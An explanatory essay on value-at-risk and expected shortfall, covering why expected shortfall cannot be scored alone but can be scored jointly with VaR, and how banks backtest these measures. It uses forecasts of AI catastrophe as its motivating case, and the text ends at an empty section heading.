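# Elicitability, backtesting and unverifiable tail estimates for AI catastrophe

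## Two measures of the worst outcomes, and what it means to check them

Value-at-risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES) each put one number on how bad the worst outcomes of an activity could be. Both come from finance, where a bank has to decide how much money to hold against heavy trading losses. VaR is the threshold at which the worst outcomes begin, and ES is the average loss across those outcomes. Bank supervisors long based their rules on VaR. After the crisis of 2007–08 exposed weaknesses in those rules, the Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for bank supervision, moved from VaR to ES in its rules on market losses to capture what it called "tail risk".

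Writers on AI risk have started to use both measures. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes them for workflows in which an AI system takes over a step, such as picking goods in a warehouse. Forecasts of larger harms are harder to check. A bank learns its losses each trading day, so within a year it has about 250 outcomes to compare with its forecasts. An AI catastrophe has not happened, may happen only once, and in the worst case could leave nobody to make the comparison.

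### Loss, tail level, VaR and ES

A loss is the size of the harm over a stated period, written as a positive number, so that larger is worse. The unit can be dollars or deaths, as long as every outcome is measured on the same scale. Some finance papers use profits instead, so the worst outcomes have the lowest values, and a level of 0.01 in those papers corresponds to 0.99 here.

The tail level, α, is the share of outcomes that lie outside the tail. At α = 0.99 the tail is the worst 1% of outcomes.

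VaR at level α is the smallest loss x such that the chance of a loss no greater than x is at least α. In symbols, with L for the uncertain loss and P for probability:

VaR(α) = min { x : P(L ≤ x) ≥ α }

Statisticians would call this a quantile, the same kind of object as a median, only much further out.

ES at level α is the average loss over the worst 1 − α of outcomes. The formal definition, which Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, set beside that of VaR, takes the VaR at every level from α up to 1 and averages them:

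ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1

Many authors call expected shortfall (ES) conditional value-at-risk. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) describe VaR as the *minimum* loss in the worst 1% of cases and ES as the *expected* loss in those cases. They found it strange that risk managers most often asked about the minimum.

Tail severity is the size of the loss given that the outcome falls in the tail. ES is the average of these losses, and VaR is only a lower bound on them.

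### Two experts with the same VaR

Suppose two experts each forecast the harm that some technology will do next year. Both assign a probability of 0.985 to no loss, 0.01 to an accident costing $10 billion, and 0.005 to a disaster. They disagree only about how large the disaster would be.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss, expert A | Loss, expert B | Chance of a loss no greater than this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
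| No harm | 0.985 | 0 | 0 | 0.985 |
| Accident | 0.010 | 10 | 10 | 0.995 |
| Disaster | 0.005 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.000 |

The VaR at α = 0.99 is the smallest loss in the table for which the last column is at least 0.99. The chance of a loss no greater than 0 is 0.985, which is too low. The chance of a loss no greater than 10 is 0.995, so the VaR is 10 for both experts. Expert B could change the disaster's loss from ten trillion dollars to a thousand trillion, or to eleven billion, and still report a VaR of 10.

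ES here is the average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes. The disaster has a probability of 0.005, so it fills half of that 1%. The other half comes from the next-worst outcome, the accident, which has a probability of 0.01, so only half of that probability counts. The average is (0.005 × 100 + 0.005 × 10) / 0.01 = 55 for expert A and (0.005 × 10,000 + 0.005 × 10) / 0.01 = 5,005 for expert B.

Averaging over exactly the worst 1% of outcomes means counting only part of the accident line, a step that shorter definitions of ES skip. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, its current rulebook on how much capital banks must hold against trading losses, describes ES as the average of all potential losses exceeding the VaR. Read literally, that wording gives 100 for expert A, because the disaster is the only loss above 10, but this averages over only the worst 0.5% of outcomes.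 Averaging over every loss of 10 or more gives 40, but this covers the worst 1.5%. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, showed that most definitions of ES agree when losses vary continuously but can differ when a single loss value has a positive probability, as in this table. The version that gives 55 is the one that keeps its good mathematical properties in both cases.

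Part of that good behaviour concerns adding risks together. Suppose that each of two sites independently has a 0.8% chance a year of losing 100, and otherwise loses nothing. Each site alone has a VaR of 0 at α = 0.99, because the chance of no loss is 0.992. For the pair, the chance of no loss drops to about 0.984, so the VaR is 100, even though the separate VaRs sum to 0. The ES is 80 for each site and about 101 for the pair, so a buffer equal to the sum of the separate figures, 160, also covers the ES of the pair. Emmer and colleagues list this failure to add up as one of the two main criticisms of VaR, the other being that VaR does not reflect how severe the losses in the far tail are.

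Raising the tail level makes VaR reflect the disaster. At α = 0.999 the VaR is 100 for expert A and 10,000 for expert B. But losses should reach or pass this threshold only about once in two hundred years, and VaR would again miss any worse outcome that either expert might have added to the table. ES at a lower level can also differ greatly from VaR at a higher one. Bank supervisors use 0.99 for VaR and 0.975 for ES because, as Nolde and Ziegel (2016) explain in *Elicitability and backtesting*, the two give similar figures under a normal distribution (about 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean). Under expert B's table, the VaR is 10 and the ES is 2,004.

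The disaster contributes nearly all of each expert's ES, 50 of expert A's 55 and 5,000 of expert B's 5,005. An ES in a case like this depends mostly on the probability and size assigned to a single event that neither expert has seen.

### Three things that checking can mean

Someone checking these forecasts may want to test whether a forecast is correct, rank it against a rival, or give the forecaster a reason to report honestly. People often call all three aims "validation", but they have different requirements for outcome data.

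**Testing** assumes the forecasts are right and asks how surprising the outcomes would then be. Banks do this by backtesting, which compares past forecasts statistically with what followed. If a bank's daily VaR at 0.99 is correct and its losses vary continuously, the loss should exceed that figure on about two or three of 250 trading days. If it did so on fifteen days, the test would reject the model. The Basel rules set capital by ES but define backtesting as a comparison with VaR. Testing needs a long run of outcomes, each matched to a forecast made beforehand.

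When a bank passes a backtest, it means only that the test did not reject the bank's model. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, quote the statistician Ronald Fisher's remark that a null hypothesis "is never proved or established", and Nolde and Ziegel add that supervisors can virtually never control the chance that a wrong model passes, because there are too many ways to be wrong. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, studied an expert who knows nothing about the process but knows the test in advance and makes forecasts strategically to pass it. They found that this false expert can also pass many tests that would rarely reject a true expert.

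Experts A and B show how little evidence may be available for a test. By both experts' figures, the chance of ten years without a disaster is about 95%, and the chance of a hundred such years is about 61%. Their tables differ only on the disaster line, so until a disaster happens, each year's outcome counts equally for or against both experts.

**Ranking** means comparing two forecasters on the same cases to see which did better. A scoring function gives each forecast a penalty based on the outcome, and the forecaster with the lower average penalty ranks higher. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, stress that scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of situations, because some things are harder to predict than others. Otherwise, a weather forecaster scored in a calm season could beat a better one scored in a stormy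 season.

The penalty used to score a forecast also has to suit the quantity being forecast. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters. A statistician who knew the process reported the true mean for each day, an optimist said 5 every day, and a pessimist said 0.05 every day. Under squared error the statistician did best, with an average penalty of 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error the pessimist scored slightly better than the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97, because the median minimizes expected absolute error, and in this process the median is less than half the mean. Gneiting concluded that whoever asks for a forecast must either announce the penalty in advance or name the feature of the distribution they want and use a penalty that suits it. VaR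 has suitable penalties, but ES has them only when the forecaster reports it together with VaR.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein proved in *Comparative testing of experts* that, unlike tests of one expert at a time, a simple test based on reputation can always identify which of two experts knows the true distribution, to any desired precision and within a fixed, finite time. But if A and B both report only a VaR, their reports are identical, so their penalties would be identical even after a thousand years of data including several disasters.

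**Giving a reason for honesty** concerns the moment of the forecast, before there is any outcome at all. Forecasters may shade their numbers to look prudent, to avoid alarm or to stay near their colleagues. A proper scoring rule is a rule for scoring probabilities under which a forecaster does best, by her own expectations, when she reports what she believes. Take the squared penalty for the probability p of a disaster: (1 − p)² if the disaster comes and p² if it does not. An expert who believes the chance is 0.005 expects to pay

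0.005 × (1 − p)² + 0.995 × p²

and that sum is smallest at exactly p = 0.005. Saying 0.001 to calm people, or 0.05 to scare them, raises the penalty she expects.

This use of scores needs far less data than the others. A single future outcome is enough, because the incentive depends on the score the forecaster expects. However, somebody must be going to observe that outcome, and the forecaster must believe that the score will then be settled. The incentive encourages only sincerity, so an expert with a baseless belief still has every reason to report it exactly.

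### The line without data

Forecasts of AI catastrophe mostly give a probability for the disaster line of such a table. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 5% chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. Such forecasts often leave out the size of the loss. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about severity on a scale whose top level for financial harm covered all damage above $100 billion. If expert A raised the disaster loss from 100 to 101, A and B could still give identical answers on that scale.

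Neither entry in the row is based on a record of past events. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that people have imagined but that have not occurred, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Experts A and B disagree about an event that has been imagined but has not occurred. Neither table has a row for unimagined events, so both ES figures leave them out.

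A lack of past cases does not settle the probability of an event, even one that people have described well. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a frequentist, who estimates probabilities from observed frequencies, may assign a probability of 0 to something that has never happened. A Bayesian, who starts with a prior probability and revises it as evidence comes in, will assign a probability above 0. How far above depends heavily on the prior.

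Perrier works around the shortage of data by starting from the losses of a comparable system without AI and adding a small probability of an extreme failure, whose loss is drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts estimate that probability and the heaviness of the tail, and the analyst corrects both estimates as incidents accumulate. This is reasonable for a warehouse robot, which fails often enough for these corrections. For catastrophes, no incidents follow to correct the experts' estimates. Testing, ranking and the incentive to be honest all depend on observing the outcome, so what they can still do here is an open question.

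## Why value-at-risk can be scored alone and expected shortfall cannot

Even if losses arrived every year and everyone agreed on their size, no scoring penalty would reliably favour the correct expected shortfall (ES) when it is reported without value-at-risk (VaR), however long the record. A few lines of algebra show why and suggest a solution, which is to ask for both figures and score them together.

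### What a suitable penalty has to do

A scoring function S(r, x) assigns a penalty to a report r when the loss turns out to be x. The expected score is the average of S(r, x) over all possible losses, weighted by their probabilities.

Gneiting calls a scoring function consistent for a feature of a distribution, such as its mean or its VaR, if no report has a lower expected score than the true value of that feature. The function is strictly consistent if every other report has a higher expected score. A feature is elicitable if some scoring function is strictly consistent for it. The definition requires strict consistency because a constant score is consistent for every feature, as Brehmer (2017) notes in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, since all reports do equally well under it.

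Elicitability also depends on which distributions are under consideration. The variance, for example, is not elicitable in general. Brehmer points out that it becomes elicitable if every candidate distribution has a mean of zero, because the variance is then the average squared loss. Statisticians call a feature "not elicitable" when no score works across a reasonably wide class of distributions.

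Scoring functions apply to a single reported number, while proper scoring rules apply to probabilities or whole distributions. Gneiting showed that any consistent scoring function gives a proper scoring rule when it is applied to the feature computed from the forecaster's distribution. But this rule gives the same penalty to any two distributions that share the feature, such as those of experts A and B, which have the same VaR.

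### Squared error and the mean

Squared error, S(r, x) = (x − r)², is strictly consistent for the mean. Write m for the mean of the loss L, and E for an expected value. For any report r,

E(L − r)² = E(L − m)² + (r − m)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the report. The second is zero at r = m and positive everywhere else, so the mean is the unique best report.

If a loss is 0 with probability 3/4 and 4 with probability 1/4, its mean is 1. With squared error as the penalty, a report of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3, while a report of 0 or 2 has an expected penalty of 4.

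This argument needs the average squared loss to be finite, which it may not be for very heavy-tailed losses. Every report then has an infinite expected penalty, so squared error cannot distinguish between reports, though other penalties can. Savage showed in 1971 that the consistent scores for the mean are essentially those of the form φ(x) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(x − r), where φ is a convex function and φ′ its slope. Squared error is the case φ(x) = x². With φ(x) = x²/(1 + |x|), which grows only in proportion to x for large losses, the score needs only a finite mean.

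### The quantile score and VaR

For VaR at level α, the standard penalty is the quantile score:

S(v, x) = (1 − α)v + max(x − v, 0)

The forecaster's penalty is 1 − α times the threshold v, plus any amount by which the loss exceeds v. A higher threshold raises the first term every year, and a lower one raises the second term in years when the loss exceeds it.

Raising v by a small step d increases the charge by (1 − α)d and reduces the expected overshoot by d × P(L > v). This lowers their expected sum as long as P(L > v) is greater than 1 − α, or equivalently P(L ≤ v) is less than α. The best report is therefore the smallest v for which P(L ≤ v) is at least α, which is the definition of VaR.

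For example, suppose the loss is a whole number from 1 to 10, each with probability 0.1, and α = 0.75. The chance of a loss of at most 7 is 0.7 and of at most 8 is 0.8, so the VaR is 8.

| Reported v | Charge, 0.25 × v | Expected overshoot | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 7 | 1.75 | 0.60 | 2.35 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.30 | 2.30 |
| 9 | 2.25 | 0.10 | 2.35 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.00 | 2.50 |

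The quantile score doesn't always single out VaR, which can matter for forecasts of rare disasters. If P(L ≤ v) equals α exactly over a range of values, every report in that range has the same expected score. Suppose an expert gives a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of a loss of 1,000. Her VaR at α = 0.99 is 0, but any report v between 0 and 1,000 has an expected penalty of 0.01v + 0.01 × (1,000 − v) = 10. The score is strictly consistent only for distributions with a unique quantile at level α. Bank losses usually meet this condition because they vary continuously, but the forecasts of experts who answer in round percentages may well not.

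### A condition that every elicitable feature meets

Kent Osband found a necessary condition for elicitability in his 1985 doctoral thesis. A mixture of two loss distributions, F and G, draws the loss from F with probability λ and from G otherwise. If F and G have the same value t of an elicitable feature, then every mixture of them also has the value t.

Brehmer gives a proof that takes three steps:

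1. The feature is elicitable, so it has a strictly consistent scoring function S. The expected score of any report r under the mixture is (1 − λ) times its expected score under F plus λ times its expected score under G. This holds because an expected value is a probability-weighted sum, and the mixture's probabilities are themselves weighted averages.
2. Under F the report t has a lower expected score than any other report, because t is the true value there. The same is true under G.
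3. The report t therefore also has the lowest weighted average, and it is the only report that does. Since S is strictly consistent, the unique best report under the mixture is the mixture's true value. So that value is t.

The mean passes this test, since a mixture of two distributions with mean t also has mean t. VaR passes too, because if P(L ≤ x) first reaches α at the same x under F and under G, the weighted average of the two probabilities also first reaches α at that x.

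The variance is not elicitable, because mixing two distributions with the same variance can produce a different variance. For example, a certain loss of 0 and a certain loss of 1 both have a variance of 0, but an equal mixture of them has a variance of 1/4.

A feature can pass the test without being elicitable. Heinrich showed in 2013 that this is true of the mode, the most likely value. For a single number, passing the test is sufficient if the feature also changes continuously with the distribution and some technical assumptions hold.

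### ES breaks the condition

We can compare a certain loss with a gamble at α = 0.5, where expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss over the worst half of outcomes.

| Distribution | P(loss = 0) | P(loss = 2) | P(loss = 4) | Worst half | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain loss | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 throughout | 2 |
| Gamble | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | half 4s, half 0s | 2 |
| Equal mixture | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | one quarter 4s, three quarters 2s | 2.5 |

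Both distributions have an ES of 2, but their mixture has an ES of 2.5. ES therefore violates Osband's condition, so no scoring function is strictly consistent for it. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015) credits this result to Weber, who gave an example in 2006, and to Gneiting.

The ES goes up because mixing changes which outcomes fall in the worst half. The gamble's worst half includes some zeros, but in the mixture's worst half, 2s from the certain loss replace them. The certain loss therefore makes up three quarters of the mixture's worst half, even though the coin was fair.

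Suppose a score for ES worked for both the certain loss and the gamble. A report of 2 would then have the lowest expected penalty under each of them and, because expected scores are linear in the distribution, under their mixture too. A forecaster who knew the mixture was the true distribution and correctly reported its ES of 2.5 would therefore expect a higher penalty than a rival who reported 2, and more data would make that result more certain. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) concludes more generally that if a feature is not elicitable, comparing forecast errors cannot show which of several forecasts is best, whichever error measure one picks.

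The problem remains with smoother distributions. A loss uniform between 2 and 4 and a loss uniform between 0.5 and 4.5 both have an ES of 3.5 at α = 0.5, while their equal mixture has an ES of about 3.52. The gap is smaller, but a strictly consistent score can exist only if the gap is zero.

ES can be scored alone if the class of distributions is narrow enough. Among normal distributions with mean zero, ES at α = 0.975 is always about 2.34 standard deviations. A forecaster's ES then implies an average squared loss, which is elicitable, so losses on ordinary days would be enough to score ES forecasts. But this works only because assuming normality fixes the shape of the tail in advance, and for catastrophes people usually disagree about that shape.

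### The pair can be scored

The repair starts from a link between ES and the quantile score. Every loss in the tail equals the VaR plus some overshoot, which may be zero. So the average tail loss equals the VaR plus the average overshoot within the tail:

ES = VaR + E max(L − VaR, 0) / (1 − α)

The right-hand side is the expected quantile score of the VaR, divided by 1 − α. In the example with losses from 1 to 10, the lowest expected score was 2.30, so the right-hand side is 2.30 / 0.25 = 9.2. Computing ES directly gives the same number. The worst 25% of outcomes includes the losses of 10 and 9, each with probability 0.1, and half of the 0.1 probability of a loss of 8, so ES = (0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.05 × 8) / 0.25 = 9.2.

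It helps to have a name for the same expression at any threshold v, not just at the VaR:

M(v) = v + E max(L − v, 0) / (1 − α)

M(v) is the expected quantile score divided by a constant, so it is smallest when v is the VaR, and its smallest value is ES. In the example, M(6) = 10, M(7) = 9.4, M(8) = 9.2 and M(9) = 9.4.

This explains the problem with mixtures. At any fixed v, M(v) is an expected value, so for a mixture it is the weighted average of the two separate values. If two distributions share a VaR, the ES of their mixture is therefore the weighted average of their ES figures. If their VaRs differ, no single threshold is best for both, so the mixture's ES is higher than that average. In the counterexample, the certain loss has a VaR of 2 and the gamble has a VaR of 0, but an ES report omits the VaR.

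Fissler and Ziegel proved that the pair (VaR, ES) is elicitable, for distributions with a finite mean and a unique quantile at level α. Statisticians describe the two features as jointly elicitable. For positive losses, a convenient score for a reported VaR of v and a reported ES of e, with e greater than 0, is

S(v, e, x) = v/e + max(x − v, 0) / ((1 − α)e) + ln e − 1

where ln is the natural logarithm. Nolde and Ziegel use this score in their simulations, multiplied by the constant 1 − α, which changes no ranking.

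The expected score has a short form, because the first two terms average to M(v)/e:

E S(v, e, L) = M(v)/e + ln e − 1

For any fixed positive e, the score depends on v only through M(v)/e, which is smallest where M(v) is smallest. The v that minimises the score is therefore the VaR, whatever ES the forecaster reports.

When v is the VaR, M(v) equals ES and the expected score is ES/e + ln e − 1. Its slope with respect to e is (e − ES)/e², which is negative when e is below ES and positive when e is above it. Reporting e = ES therefore uniquely minimises the expected score, and the minimum is ln ES.

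In the example with losses from 1 to 10, a forecaster who reports the true pair, v = 8 and e = 9.2, has a penalty of about 2.09 in any year when the loss is 8 or less. A loss of 10 exceeds the threshold by 2, which adds 2 / (0.25 × 9.2) = 0.87 to the penalty. The expected penalty over all ten losses is 2.219.

| Reported v | Reported e | Expected joint score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (true) | 9.2 (true) | 2.219 |
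| 8 | 8.5 | 2.222 |
| 8 | 10 | 2.223 |
| 7 | 9.2 | 2.241 |
| 6 | 10 | 2.303 |
| 6 | 9.2 | 2.306 |

The joint score also works for the mixture on which every score for ES alone fails. Reporting the mixture's true pair, (2, 2.5), gives an expected score of 0.916, which is lower than the 0.943 for reporting (2, 2) and the 1.193 for reporting (0, 2). The pair does not violate Osband's condition here, because the two distributions in the mixture have different pairs, (2, 2) for the certain loss and (0, 2) for the gamble.

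The joint elicitability of VaR and ES surprised some specialists. Statisticians already knew that the variance is elicitable together with the mean, because the pair can be converted one-to-one into the averages of the loss and the squared loss, each of which has its own score. No such conversion was available for VaR and ES, and Frongillo and Kash conjectured in 2015 that joint elicitability was generally impossible without one. Osband had claimed in his thesis that any score for a quantile and another quantity must be a sum of two separate scores. Fissler and Ziegel showed that both were wrong. The joint score contains the term v/e, which combines the two reports and prevents the score from being split into two, and Fissler and colleagues use this to illustrate why ES has no score of its own.

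Acerbi and Székely proposed a different joint score in 2014. It needs a constant W, fixed in advance, such that ES is always less than W times VaR. Nolde and Ziegel object that nobody can say in general how large W has to be. No W is large enough for a disaster so rare that the chance of any loss is less than 1 − α, because the VaR is then 0 and the ES is positive. The logarithmic score does not need W and accepts a VaR of 0.

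The general theorem behind these scores needed a correction. In the *Supplement to "Erratum: Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle"* (2019), Fissler and Ziegel presented a scoring function that met all the conditions of their original theorem but could still give a false report a better score than the true one. When the outcome was certain to be 0, the true pair (0, 0) scored −2 and an absurd pair scored about −11.6, which is better because lower scores are better. They added a condition on which pairs a forecaster may report. The logarithmic score meets that condition, and the two-step minimisation above does not rely on the faulty part of the proof.

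### Scoring in two steps

A more obvious way to score a forecast of tail severity is to wait for a loss that falls in the tail and compare it with the forecast by squared error. This works if the threshold is fixed in advance. For example, a forecast of the average loss among events costing at least $10 billion can be scored by ignoring every smaller event and applying squared error to the rest. Gneiting proved a general version of this: multiplying a score by a weight that depends only on the outcome gives a valid score for the same feature of a reweighted distribution. In this example, the weight is 1 for losses of at least $10 billion and 0 for smaller ones.

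The threshold for ES is the VaR, which depends on the distribution, so it is not fixed. Emmer and colleagues therefore evaluate the two in sequence. The forecaster first reports the VaR, which the quantile score can evaluate. With that VaR held fixed, squared error on the losses at or above it evaluates the reported average. Emmer and colleagues call a feature conditionally elicitable if it becomes elicitable once another elicitable feature is held fixed, and they showed that ES has this property when losses vary continuously.

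Conditional elicitability lets an analyst check the VaR and expected shortfall parts of a forecast separately, but it is less useful for ranking forecasters. Suppose one forecaster reports a VaR of 8 and another reports 6. The expected shortfall step would evaluate the first on losses of 8 and above and the second on losses of 6 and above, so their penalties would come from different events. The joint score avoids this because it scores both forecasters on every outcome. Emmer and colleagues warn that validating the parts separately does not necessarily lead to the best choice of model.

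Suppose all forecasters of a rare catastrophe agree that the chance of any loss in a given year is less than 1%. At α = 0.99 they then all have a VaR of 0, and ES is the average loss divided by 0.01. For example, a site with a 0.8% chance of losing 100 has an average loss of 0.8 and an ES of 80. Within this group, ES is elicitable on its own because the mean is. The obstacle from the counterexample disappears because everyone agrees on where the tail begins. However, the loss almost never occurs, so the scores almost never reflect how large it is.

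### How many numbers a forecaster has to report

Some features can be scored only together with others. The elicitation complexity of a feature is the smallest number of features, including itself, that a forecaster must report together for the whole set to be elicitable. Fissler and Ziegel, who call it "elicitability order", adapted the idea from earlier work by Lambert and co-authors.

The mean and VaR have a complexity of one, while the variance and ES have a complexity of two. For ES, the counterexample rules out one, and the joint score achieves two. A measure that averages ES over several levels has a complexity at most one higher than the number of levels. For example, to be scored on the average of ES at 0.975 and ES at 0.99, a forecaster would report three numbers, the VaR at each level and the average itself. Fissler and Ziegel suspect that a measure which puts any weight on the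 single worst possible outcome has no finite complexity. Other features of the far tail may also be impossible to score.

*Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (Fissler, Liu and co-authors, 2024) extends joint scoring with VaR from ES to other measures that depend only on the part of the distribution beyond the VaR. ES is the mean of that part. The paper shows that if a feature is elicitable for ordinary distributions, the same feature computed on the tail alone is jointly elicitable with VaR. Each such tail measure can therefore be scored if the VaR is reported too.

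Someone who insists on a single number could instead choose a measure with a complexity of one. VaR is one such measure. The expectile is another, and it avoids the two main criticisms of VaR. At level τ it is the number z for which

τ × E max(L − z, 0) = (1 − τ) × E max(z − L, 0)

At τ = 0.5 the expectile z is the mean. At higher levels z rises until the expected amount by which losses exceed it is only a small fraction of the expected amount by which they fall below it. Emmer and colleagues cite a proof by Ziegel that expectiles are the only elicitable measures with all the good properties that finance calls coherence, but they did not recommend replacing ES with them. Expectiles may report a benefit from spreading risk where there is none, when two risks rise and fall together without being proportional to each other. They are also harder to explain than an average over the worst 1% of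 outcomes.

### What the repair costs

The joint score ranks pairs of VaR and ES forecasts, so a better ES forecast can score worse because it comes with a worse VaR. In the table of joint scores above, the forecaster who reported (6, 9.2) had the ES exactly right, and the one who reported (8, 8.5) had it wrong. But the second has the lower expected penalty, 2.222 against 2.306, because the first forecaster's VaR of 6 was too low.

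A wrong VaR also changes which ES report scores best. A forecaster who reports v = 6 gets the best expected score by reporting e = M(6) = 10, not the true ES of 9.2. If two forecasters both report v = 6, the one who reports the correct ES therefore ranks below the one who reports 10. Nolde and Ziegel note that when VaR is scored alone and two forecasts lie on the same side of the true value, the closer one always has the better expected score. In their 2019 supplement, Fissler and Ziegel show that this ordering can fail for the ES part of a (VaR, ES) pair.

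The other cost is that there are many joint scores and no obvious default. Take any function H that rises ever more slowly, so that its slope H′ is positive and decreasing. The score

H(e) + H′(e) × (v + max(x − v, 0)/(1 − α) − e)

is strictly consistent for the pair, given a unique quantile and finite expected scores. Its expected value is H(e) + H′(e) × (M(v) − e), which is the height at M(v) of the straight line that touches the curve H at e. Such a line never lies below the curve and meets it only at e, so the best e is M(v), and the best v is the one that makes M(v) smallest. Choosing H = ln gives the logarithmic score. Nolde and Ziegel also use the square root. One can add any consistent score for VaR to the result and it remains valid.

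All of these scores rank the true forecast best on average, but they can rank two mistaken forecasters differently. For example, suppose the true VaR is 4 and the true ES is 10. If two forecasters both report the correct VaR, but one reports an ES of 5 and the other an ES of 22, some of these scores give the better result to the first forecaster and others to the second.

| Score | Extra expected penalty for e = 5 | Extra expected penalty for e = 22 | Who ranks higher |
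|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.307 | 0.243 | The forecaster who reported 22 |
| Square root | 0.192 | 0.249 | The forecaster who reported 5 |

The square-root score penalises halving the true ES exactly as much as doubling it. The logarithmic score penalises halving more, so it suits someone who is more worried about understating disasters. Neither score is statistically more correct. Requiring one forecast to beat another under every valid score would avoid the choice, but Nolde and Ziegel report that this almost never happened in the data examples of Ehm and co-authors.

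One practical way to narrow the choice of score is to require that the ranking stay the same when someone restates all losses in millions of dollars instead of dollars. The logarithmic score meets this requirement because changing the units leaves v/e and the overshoot term unchanged and shifts ln e by the same amount for every forecaster. The square-root score also meets it, because changing the units multiplies every penalty by the same factor. Fissler and colleagues mention an exponential version that does not guarantee this. More than one candidate still remains, and the choice between them can change which forecaster ranks first. Anyone who plans to rank forecasters by a joint score, as in the comparative backtests that some statisticians propose for banks, therefore has to announce the score before the forecasts come in.

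## Backtesting: forecasts against a record of outcomes

A score ranks forecasters against one another. Supervisors test a single bank without a score, by counting the days on which it lost more than its value-at-risk (VaR), a method that dates from 1996.

### Counting the bad days

Supervisors call these days exceptions, and a correct VaR at α = 0.99 produces an average of 2.5 of them in 250 days. The Basel Committee's rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), sort the count into three zones, each with a multiplier that helps set how much capital the bank must hold. The last three columns below are binomial probabilities, which assume that exceptions on different days are independent.

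| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance if losses exceed the VaR on 1% of days (correct) | On 2% of days | On 3% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

An accurate bank almost never lands in the red zone, so a red result is strong evidence against the model. A green result is much weaker evidence in its favour, because a bank whose losses exceed its VaR twice as often as they should still gets one 44% of the time. Moving the cut-off makes one kind of error rarer and the other more common. If supervisors acted only at seven exceptions or more, they would wrongly flag an accurate bank about 1.4% of the time, but they would pass the bank in the last column 37.5% of the time.

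The count also doesn't reflect the size of the losses. A bank with a VaR of 10 that loses 11 on each of three days in a year is in the green zone, and so is one that loses 11, 50 and 400. The count doesn't show whether the exceptions came in one week or were spread over the year, which risk managers usually check by eye.

### The dispute over expected shortfall

After Gneiting showed in 2011 that expected shortfall (ES) is not elicitable, many people in finance concluded that nobody could backtest it. Critics attacked the Basel Committee's 2013 proposal to base banks' capital requirements on ES for this reason. The international body of insurance supervisors chose value at risk (VaR) for its own capital standard, partly because it saw no way to backtest ES.

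In *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Szekely (2014) rejected the belief that expected shortfall cannot be backtested because it is not elicitable. They argued that elicitability helps to choose between models that forecast the same thing, whereas a supervisor has to judge each bank's model on an absolute scale. Supervisors had never used the elicitability of VaR in their tests. They could test VaR by counting the days when losses exceeded it, because each day is a yes-or-no event with a known probability if the model is correct.

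They supported the argument with three tests of ES. The second, which they call Z₂, uses the fact that when losses vary continuously, (1 − α) × ES equals the average, over all days, of the loss on exception days and zero on other days. At α = 0.975, with 250 days, the test works like this:

1. For each day, record the VaR and ES that the bank reported beforehand and the loss that followed.
2. On each day when the loss exceeded the VaR, divide the loss by the reported ES. Count every other day as zero.
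3. Add up these ratios and divide by the expected number of exceptions, 250 × 0.025 = 6.25.
4. Subtract the result from 1.

Z₂ is zero on average for correct forecasts and negative for forecasts that understate the risk. Suppose a bank reports a VaR of 10 and an ES of 12 every day and has six exceptions, with losses of 11, 11, 12, 12, 13 and 13. The losses sum to 72, so their ratios to ES sum to 6, and Z₂ = 1 − 6/6.25 = 0.04. If the six losses are instead 11, 11, 12, 20, 40 and 50, the ratios sum to 12 and Z₂ = −0.92. Both years have six exceptions, close to the 6.25 expected.

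Acerbi and Szekely proposed −0.7 and −1.8 as the boundaries of the amber and red zones, which would make the second year above amber. With most of the distributions they tried, a correct model scores below −0.7 about 5% of the time and below −1.8 about 0.01% of the time. For the heaviest tails they tried, the 0.01% point was about −4.4, so a red boundary of −1.8 would reject correct forecasts too often. They considered this "probably a good thing", because such tails are a problem in themselves.

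Z₂ responds to both the number of exceptions and their size. Z₁ averages the ratios over exception days only, so it responds to size alone and makes sense only after a separate test of the VaR. Z₃ uses the position of each day's loss within the bank's whole forecast distribution, so the bank must store that distribution every day.

In simulations of 250 trading days, or one year, these tests usually detected bad forecasts more often than the count did. In one case, losses were 22% larger than a heavy-tailed forecast implied. With a false-alarm rate of about 4%, Z₂ detected the problem 51.8% of the time and the count 37.4%. In another case, the forecast had thin tails, and the true losses had the same variance but much heavier tails. The count detected this 12.0% of the time, Z₂ 12.3% and Z₃ 49.1%, so even the best of the three missed a badly misjudged tail about half the time.

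### What "backtestable" means

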